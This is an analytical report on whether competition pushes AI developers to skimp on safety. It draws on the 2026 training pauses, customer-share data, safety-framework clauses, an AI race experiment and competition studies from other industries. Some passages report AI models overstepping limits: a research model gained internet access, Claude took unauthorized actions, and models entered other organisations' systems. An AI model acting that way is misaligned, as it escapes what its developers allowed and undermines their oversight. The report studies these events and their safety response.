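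The next pause followed within weeks. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest generation of models, evaluating them, and running them with tools, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the pause applied only to internal research, while ChatGPT and the API kept running. By 24 October, OpenAI had resumed training after a security overhaul, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause probably set OpenAI back by more than the time it lasted, because OpenAI also lost at least some of the computing time it had used on the training run involved in the incident. It decided not to restart that run and planned a new one with more alignment work.

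Anthropic was slowing parts of its own work at about the same time. In August, when OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. By 1 September, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) had reported that Anthropic had paused some work after its own incidents and resumed most of it under new safeguards. According to 千龙网, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and stopped non-essential training. Moving product engineers could slow work on the features customers see, while a pause in research may not affect those features for months.

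Anthropic's latest delay is the longest of the 2026 training slowdowns with a stated length. The company postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its models' alignment and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic said no particular incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 technical employees moved from frontier work to projects that included alignment, while the company kept selling its current models.

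A six-week delay in pretraining doesn't have to delay a release by six weeks. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would set Anthropic back much less than it seems. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that somebody would probably expose Anthropic if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. His reply is a reason to doubt outright deception, but a real delay could still fall at a convenient time.

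In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone loses nearly all its chance of commercial leadership, but only because its rivals finish about four years earlier. The 2026 slowdowns, by contrast, lasted weeks, and both leading companies took part.

### Setbacks nobody chose

Developers also fall behind when a model is late or disappointing, but they can recover, as Google did. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to build a hugely popular chat assistant with it. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's competing assistant, Bard, contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. By 2025, Google's Gemini models were among the best available. Google was able to catch up because it had its own chips, a very profitable search business and products that billions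 of people already used.

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. The company then invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, hired its founder to lead Meta's AI work, and offered leading researchers enormous pay packages. It still has the computing power of a frontier developer. However, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, describes the American business market as a two-way race between OpenAI and Anthropic that is becoming a three-way one, and the third company is neither Meta nor Google. (Google may be doing better than this suggests, because Ramp doesn't count AI features inside other software, which is how many businesses get Gemini.)

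The third company is Elon Musk's xAI, which Ramp lists as SpaceXAI. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 6.3 percent of businesses paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 percentage points from September, an increase of more than half in one month. He credits a good coding product and a popular consumer agent, and mentions the company's huge computing resources. He thinks it could rise as quickly as Anthropic did.

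These companies all had the money to try again. Inflection AI, a well-funded start-up, stopped competing at the frontier in 2024 after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Google or Meta could survive several bad years, but a developer with large commitments and no other business might not. If Anthropic, which has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud companies, lost ground, its fall in rank might matter less than earning too little to pay for the next attempt.

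### Business customers in 2026

The most detailed public record of how customers responded during 2026 is the Ramp AI Index, which covers only Ramp's own customers. In Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, the sample is more than 70,000 American organisations, a large proportion of them in technology. These are the shares that paid each company:

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead in points |
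|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% | 2 |
| July | almost 44% | about 40% | about 4 |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by the spring. OpenAI began to grow faster in the third quarter and narrowed the gap, but it did not regain first place. Kharazian told TechCrunch that OpenAI's latest products appealed strongly to software developers, while Anthropic's Fable model struggled because of its high price and strict data storage rules, according to Kitson. In October, Anthropic widened its lead while OpenAI's share stayed flat.

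OpenAI narrowed the gap from July to September, even though it had slowed its most advanced research and put its largest planned run on hold. It fell further behind in October, after the second pause. Neither change is good evidence about the effect of a pause, because customers were still using models that OpenAI had trained earlier.

The changes are also small. One percentage point is about 700 businesses, and small differences between Ramp's monthly reports may have other causes. For example, the share of businesses paying for any AI product was nearly 56 percent in July. In Kharazian's figures, it rose 0.66 points in September and 1 point in October to reach 56.8 percent, which implies about 55.1 percent in August. Either the share fell in August or Ramp revised its earlier figures.

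The index also misses much of the market. It leaves out companies that manage their spending with other systems, such as American Express, and many large corporations do. It covers little consumer use, which matters more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, so OpenAI could lose millions of ChatGPT users without any change in the table.

### Why customer share can hide a change in revenue

Many businesses pay both companies. In October, 44.8 percent of businesses in the sample paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, which adds up to 85.4 percent. But only 56.8 percent paid any AI company, so at least 28.6 percent paid both, or about seven in ten of OpenAI's customers in the sample. If a business that pays both moved most of its work to Claude but kept a few ChatGPT subscriptions, the table would not change.

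Spending is also concentrated. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The median business in that top 1 percent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. In a sample of 70,000 businesses, the top 1 percent is 700. If those 700 spent roughly equal amounts and a tenth of them moved all their spending from one company to the other, about 8 percent of the two companies' combined revenue would move, but their customer shares would change by at most 0.1 percentage points.

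In October, Anthropic gained more customers than OpenAI, but spending on tokens grew faster at OpenAI, by 2.1 percent compared with 0.5 percent at Anthropic. Whether OpenAI's pause appears to have hurt it therefore depends on which measure one chooses.

Kharazian adds that the biggest spenders are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, and that their spending tends to rise and fall together. A bad month for those companies could look like a failure by an AI developer. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so a developer that fell behind at coding would risk much more revenue than one would expect from its number of customers.

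### Why a short pause barely shows

Even if a pause of a week or two drove customers away, the loss would be hard to detect in monthly data. A business that pays at the start of the month and leaves in the middle still counts as a customer for that month. One with an annual contract may be counted long after its staff stop using the product.

The effects of a training pause also arrive late. Altman expected the August pause to affect releases after the next one, so customers couldn't respond to a missing model until it would otherwise have come out. If a new model normally raised a developer's share by 2 percentage points in the month after release, about as much as SpaceXAI gained in October, a two-week delay would leave the share roughly 1 point lower at the end of that month. The developer might make up the difference the following month. Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points in October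 without an obvious cause, so a temporary shortfall of this size could easily go unnoticed.

New models make the comparison harder still. Astra came out within about five weeks of the first announced pause in work on it, and may have attracted more customers than the pause deterred. OpenAI might have done even better that month without the slowdown, but there is no way to observe that.

Computing capacity also complicates this question. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan in September. Use of Astra had strained its computing capacity, and it wanted to protect the service for existing subscribers. A fall in new subscriptions that month would therefore have been a sign of too much demand. Training and serving customers can also use the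 same chips, so a company that pauses training might be able to serve more customers for a while, if it can move that work to the idle machines.

Falling prices also make revenue harder to interpret. The average price of a million tokens fell by 21 percent in a month, according to Kharazian. A developer whose average price fell that much could sell about 27 percent more tokens and still report flat sales. Some of the price pressure comes from competitors, but customers may also be moving to cheaper models, which would lower the average even if no model's price changed.

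The two leaders slowed down at about the same time. OpenAI paused work in August and September, and Anthropic paused or froze some of its training over the summer. If each lost a few weeks, their ranking might not change, even if both lost ground to SpaceXAI or Google. Isolating the effect of slowing down would require a long pause by one company while its closest rivals carried on, with no major release or chip shortage at the same time, and nothing in 2026 comes close to meeting those conditions.

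### How costly the slowdowns were

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The claim is plausible because OpenAI had to stop experiments, rebuild research systems and run extra monitoring. But delays to research don't necessarily mean lost customers, and the Ramp figures are consistent with OpenAI having lost none.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. By his own estimate of the gaps, he is right about the effect on a company's rank in capability. The effect on revenue is much less certain and depends on how quickly sales are growing when the delay reaches customers.

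OpenAI's revenue grew by about 18 percent between the first and second quarters. By a rough calculation, if a two-week pause delayed growth at that rate by two weeks and rivals took no extra customers, OpenAI's revenue would be about 2.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, or around $160 million lower in a quarter. That is much smaller than its second-quarter operating loss of $12.3 billion.

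Anthropic's revenue grew by about 140 percent in the same period. If it were still growing that fast, a six-week setback would leave its revenue about a third lower than otherwise, but no company can grow at that rate for long. At the 0.5 percent a month that Ramp found for Anthropic's token sales to businesses in October, the same delay would lower its revenue by less than 1 percent. The loss could be larger if a rival used the time to win over Anthropic's customers, or close to zero if the delay didn't change any release date.

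Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't disprove Amodei's claim that the company has often sacrificed revenue for its mission, because it might have grown faster without those sacrifices. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate how much their own restraint hurts them. The more a pause sets a company back, the better it serves as evidence of good intentions, and the stronger the argument that rivals should have to slow down too. 刘 reports that some internet users wonder whether AI companies will start citing safety to explain training runs that went badly. It is hard for outsiders to distinguish a failed run from a delay made for safety.

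They also have a reason to understate to investors how much ground they lose by slowing down. OpenAI slowed its research in August, when some shareholders were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. Those shareholders would have welcomed Altman's assurance that a new model was still coming soon. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

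OpenAI's decision counts against the strongest version of the pessimistic view, in which a company under commercial pressure can't slow down at all. OpenAI was behind in business customers, well behind in revenue, and losing a lot of money, yet it still held back its largest planned training run. However, it had just had a serious incident, and carrying on as before might have hurt it more than holding back. It also limited the damage by continuing to work on products. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of voluntary restraint, since the company cited no incident, but Anthropic was in a stronger commercial position.

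Short pauses don't show what would happen in the much longer slowdown that some advocates of a common rule want. A company that lost nothing by stopping for two weeks might still lose nearly everything by stopping for two years, as customers gradually noticed that its models were out of date. According to Siddiqui, Altman was already discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies in September, which suggests that he didn't want to go much further alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also wants companies to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

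The clearest hint so far that caution can drive customers away comes from the data terms for Fable, a model that was already on sale. Anthropic told users it would keep their data for 30 days, and Kharazian thinks the data rules were one reason the model struggled. That fits Zarkesh's claim that competition led Anthropic to bring back zero data retention. Fable was also expensive, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the data rules. These rules are also easier for a business to notice before signing a contract than a six-week delay to a training run, which it may never learn about.

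## Has competition changed how much developers test and spend on safety?

Pauses are unusual, so how long a developer tests a model before release and how much it spends on safety each month are better evidence of its ordinary habits. But it is hard to tell whether competition caused a change in either. A company may test a model for fewer days because a rival is about to launch, because it has better tests, or because it now thinks the danger is smaller.

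### How long testers had

The clearest case of a developer shortening safety tests because of a rival is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post reported two months later that the company had squeezed its safety tests into about a week. The Wall Street Journal put the time at nine days and reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

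In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. One person who tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

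OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives some support to that reply. When OpenAI revised it the same month, the company said it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It would therefore run automated tests on every model the policy covered. When it wanted more evidence, it would add slower work, such as expert attempts to misuse a model or studies in a biology laboratory.

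A week of automated tests may well cover more than a month of manual ones, but it is less likely to find a danger that takes skilled people two months to discover. If OpenAI was releasing models more often partly to keep up with its rivals, competition could have shortened the tests even though the company also made them more efficient.

Anthropic also loosened its testing schedule in October 2024, lengthening the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It did so because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, not because of rivals. It also dropped some requirements, such as using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

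It would be misleading to say that testing time fell by about 96 percent, from six months to one week. The six months is one tester's recollection of GPT-4's testing, while the week comes from reports about another model that went through different tests.

Some safety reports also came out late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the company's tests before people start using the model, though the company may still have run them. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so a company that delays one risks a penalty.

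OpenAI seems to have tested Astra, the most closely watched release of 2026, more heavily because of the model's abilities. It expanded Astra's safety tests when it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also tested its safeguards more heavily. Going by the dates in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the extra tests. That is three times the nine days reported for GPT-4o, and Astra's preliminary tests had started even earlier. But OpenAI believed Astra was far more dangerous than GPT-4o, so the longer period doesn't necessarily mean that the tests were adequate.

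### What a careless rival changes at OpenAI

Developers publish protocols, known as safety frameworks, for keeping risks acceptable. These frameworks are useful evidence because some of them state how a rival's behaviour could change the developer's own.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model's capability is "High", meaning it significantly increases an existing danger of this kind, the company must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model, which creates a new kind of danger, also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must stop developing it until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

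A clause headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The reasoning is that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then make the change only if

- the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
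- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI writes that it added the last condition "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to just above 3 if it met the other conditions. A third company with the same clause could do the same, but neither could use the clause to go below 3. The clause therefore stops companies from undercutting one another, but the most careless developer can still lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

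Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from similar models that other companies have already released. This is a sensible way to estimate how much danger a release adds, but it also means that each careless release can make the next one look more acceptable. OpenAI's three conditions don't apply to this judgement.

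### Anthropic's promises depend on its lead

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the old policy included a commitment to pause. Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

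This is close to an admission that competition weakened a safety commitment, and it supports Zarkesh's account of why the company dropped its promise to pause. However, Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because of what rivals might do, and a race to the bottom can begin this way before any developer has cut back on safety.

The change was also less abrupt than it looks. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the old policy could easily have seemed binding.

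Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
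| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. Its promises are therefore weakest when a rival is close behind, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger.

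The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in July that a steady pace would not count, even if AI were doing much of the work and progress would otherwise have slowed.

Other parts of the policy apply whatever the company's rivals do. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve any decision to go ahead that it justifies largely by comparing its models with competitors'. An outside organisation must check about once a year that the company has followed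 its main procedures.

Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. It met one of them almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to develop an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. This kind of work has evidently continued despite looser commitments.

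### Google DeepMind compares itself with the market

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a similar reason for taking other companies into account: some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

When Google DeepMind decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It reasons that if similar models have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It can also accept its security against theft as adequate if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep stronger protections than a careless rival, whereas Google DeepMind may only need to match that rival.

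The company still has to assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first release, not counting low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. If the model reaches a critical level, the company must conclude, by its own judgement, that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

The April 2026 revision made the framework stricter in other ways. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the company now responds to some dangers earlier and has raised its security standard to cover threats from insiders and well-funded criminals. The author thinks the update is an improvement but criticises the governance section for not explaining who can block a release. A company can thus strengthen its safeguards while competing, even if it keeps the option of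 comparing itself with its rivals.

None of these texts determines what a company will do under pressure. OpenAI slowed Astra because its framework required it to, according to Axios, so a written rule had some effect even though rivals were close. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without citing any such requirement, and Amodei said it might wait longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In these cases, the companies were more cautious than a reader of only the clauses about competitors might have expected.

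### Money, staff and computing power

Spending would be the most direct test of whether competition reduces safety work, but the public figures cover too short a time. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July 2026. A single week's figure can't show whether the share had risen or fallen as competition grew.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its computing power covers a longer period, and the company seems not to have kept it. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team working on superintelligent AI had never come close to receiving that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned that month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members.

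Leike's complaint fits the pessimistic view, but a company with no rivals might also prefer new products to research that earns nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* lists several reasons why AI companies may spend too little on safety research. They may be racing for market share, and safety research is expensive and benefits other companies that didn't pay for it. Overconfident founders may also underestimate the danger, which could happen without any competitors.

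In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI "shifted resources towards safety", according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, as 刘 reports, and it covers reinforcement learning and tests in which the company's stronger models use tools. If the monitored models took up a third of OpenAI's research compute, the system's 20 percent overhead would use almost 7 percent of that compute, slightly more than Anthropic's figure for all its safety work.

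OpenAI said it strengthened its safeguards because of the Hugging Face breach, Astra's abilities and the rapid progress of its internal research. Anthropic moved engineers to security after its own incidents. Frightening incidents seem to have increased safety spending in 2026 more than pressure to match rivals' spending did. But competition may have kept earlier spending too low, since both companies made these changes only after their models had entered other organisations' systems.

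Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at "maximum speed for much longer", according to Curi and colleagues. OpenAI had already strengthened its monitoring by then. His statement suggests that even a large increase in safety spending may be too small if capability grows faster.

### Outside ratings

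The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies that publish very different information. Outside experts grade each company from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and plans for controlling highly advanced AI. They base their grades on public evidence and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and the institute averages the grades.

The Future of Life Institute published two editions of its AI Safety Index in 2025. In July, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each a D. By December, OpenAI had risen to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, while the other three companies' grades were unchanged. In both editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to control highly advanced AI.

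These companies compete for many of the same researchers and customers, so competition alone can't explain why some do so much better than others, though it could explain why none does well. The small improvements are also hard to interpret, because a company can raise its grade without testing more, by publishing more about tests it was already running. Publishing more is still useful to outsiders.

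### Do people take risks because their rivals do?

Company records can't show what a developer would have done with different rivals. Researchers can control the conditions in an experiment, but only by studying something much simpler than an AI company. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a technology.

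In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in that round. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

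Unsafe choices carried a danger that affected only the player who made them:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

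A simplified calculation from these rules shows what was at stake. Suppose that each player makes the same choice in every round, and that the race lasts nine rounds, which is the expected length. A player's average earnings are then:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
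| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the other player does. At 60 percent, Safe has the higher payoff only if the player thinks the other is at least 68 percent likely to play Safe too. At 90 percent, a 3 percent chance is enough. Someone who chose by this calculation would be much more willing to play Safe at 90 percent than at 60.

The participants didn't behave that way. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found practically no difference. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would help explain who chose Unsafe, but it didn't.

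The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved. This group did differ from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to one caption, people took more risks when the danger was higher, while the discussion and the signs of the regression results indicate that they took fewer. The second reading makes more sense given the incentives.

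### What players responded to

Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main regression covers 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onward. The strongest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have switched half the time would then switch about 65 percent of the time. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

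The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to take more risks later.

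Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At low risk, always choosing Unsafe does best. At medium risk, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. At high risk, it is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. The model roughly reproduces the experiment's results, but it fits best when success has little influence on which strategies spread and random changes are common. It is therefore a possible explanation of the participants' behaviour, but one that relies heavily on chance.

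### From players to companies

The players' tendency to copy an unsafe opponent resembles the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues describe, and OpenAI's marginal risk clause allows a cautious version of the same response. But the players saw each other's choices after every round. A developer can see when a rival releases a model but usually can't see how long the rival tested it, so it may react to a reduction in testing that didn't happen or fail to notice a real one.

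Companies also have boards, lawyers and written procedures that might restrain a hasty reaction, while the participants were individuals playing for small sums. But the players bore all the danger they created, so the game left out the carelessness that can arise when some of the harm falls on others. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their regression shows associations, not the effect of one player's move on the next.

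Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Unsafe moves paid more even apart from the prize, so some people might have chosen them without a rival. A comparison group working alone, with the same rewards for speed and the same danger of a setback, would show how much having a rival added to the risk-taking.

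## When does competition raise quality, and when does it lower it?

Researchers can compare hospitals, garages and laboratories that face many competitors with those that face few, a comparison that isn't possible in the AI industry. Such studies can test the idea that competition raises the quality that buyers can observe and may lower the quality that they can't.

### Why the hidden part can suffer

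Suppose a company that makes kettles has 100 hours of engineering time to divide between two features. Customers notice how fast a kettle boils the first time they use it. Hardly any of them test the switch that cuts the power if the kettle boils dry. Each extra hour on a feature helps less than the one before, so the company's gain could be

gain = a × √(hours on speed) + b × √(hours on the switch)

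Here, a measures how many sales a faster kettle brings in, and b measures what a safer switch is worth to the company, perhaps because it means fewer lawsuits. The company gains most if it chooses

hours on the switch = total hours / (1 + (a/b)²)

Without competitors, the company will probably sell its kettles even if they are a little slow. Suppose a and b are equal, so each feature gets 50 hours. Then a rival arrives, customers start buying whichever kettle boils faster, and a doubles. The company now spends 80 hours on speed and 20 on the switch. Its kettles are faster but more likely to start a fire, even though nobody at the company cares any less about fires.

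Competition might also make the company work harder in general, but it would have to spend 250 hours in total to give the switch its original 50. A cheaper remedy would be for a consumer magazine to test the switches and publish the results. If that doubled b as well, the company would go back to dividing its time evenly, and any extra effort would improve both features. (The travel agencies in Tsoy's model start with a high b, because they pay for their chatbots' accidents themselves.)

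### English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) has introduced competition between hospitals twice, first without public information about quality and then with some.

From 1991 to 1997, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors. Nobody published data on how well each hospital treated its patients, so buyers focused on price, the number of patients treated and waiting times. *Competition and quality*, by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, measured quality by deaths after heart attacks. It found that competition shortened waiting times but increased these deaths.

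The second reform, in 2006, gave patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned treatment. This time the government fixed the prices, and much more information about hospitals was public. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how death rates changed in areas with many hospitals and in areas with few, because hospitals with close neighbours could more easily lose patients under the reform. If the death rate had fallen from 15 to 12 percent in areas with many hospitals and from 15 to 13 percent elsewhere, for example, this method would attribute one percentage point of the fall to competition.

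Researchers concluded that competition between English hospitals saved lives without raising costs. In *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS*, Propper reports that deaths after heart attacks and deaths from all causes fell further at hospitals with more rivals nearby. Few patients study death rates, but their family doctors could use the published figures to steer them away from poor hospitals. Propper also cites evidence that hospitals with more competitors were better managed.

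The two reforms differed in pricing as well as information. In the 1990s a buyer could accept worse care in return for a lower price, but fixed prices later ruled this out. Propper notes a similar pattern in American studies. Competition mostly improves care for Medicare patients, whose prices are generally set by a regulator, but its effects vary where hospitals set their own prices. AI developers set their own prices, which puts them in the group where competition's effects are less predictable.

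The second reform also seems to have made some care worse. Most of the earlier evidence came from heart attack patients, who rarely get to choose which hospital the ambulance takes them to. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, studied planned operations, for which hospitals do compete. They counted the patients who returned to hospital as emergencies within 28 days.

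Before the reform, the average rate for hip replacements was 5.72 percent. The reform raised it by 0.57 percentage points at a hospital with the average number of rivals, compared with a hospital with none. For knee replacements, it raised the rate by 0.30 points from a base of 1.9 percent. The quality of heart bypass surgery did not change.

This probably happened because the fixed price was too low. The researchers roughly calculated that hospitals lost more money on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses, so better care would have attracted patients they couldn't afford to treat. Hospitals may also have moved effort to emergencies, since the reform reduced deaths among patients with heart attacks and broken hips.

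Patients bore the harm in each case where care got worse. The hip and knee results suggest that the original idea holds only when a seller profits from the customers that better quality attracts. A developer that loses money on the heaviest users of a fixed-price subscription may not try hard to please them.

### Customers who want leniency

Patients want good care, even if they can't always recognise it, whereas drivers who take an old car for an emissions test usually just want it to pass.

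*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could compete by being lenient but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and most stations also did repairs, which brought in far more money than the tests.

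One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, that means about one more car passed for every hundred that should have failed.

The effect was slightly larger, at 0.09 points, after the researchers allowed for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, so cleaner cars in crowded areas are unlikely to explain it. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition had a bigger effect on cars whose results mechanics could fake most easily, and new stations responded to it with more leniency than established ones.

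These customers knew exactly what they were getting, and competition gave them more of it. The harm fell on everyone who breathed the exhaust, a small hazard externality that better information for drivers would not have reduced. A customer who wants an AI model to refuse fewer requests may be in the same position as these drivers if some of the refusals protect other people.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually pays for the grade and wants a high one, while investors use it for free and want an accurate one. Nobody can check a grade's accuracy for years. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

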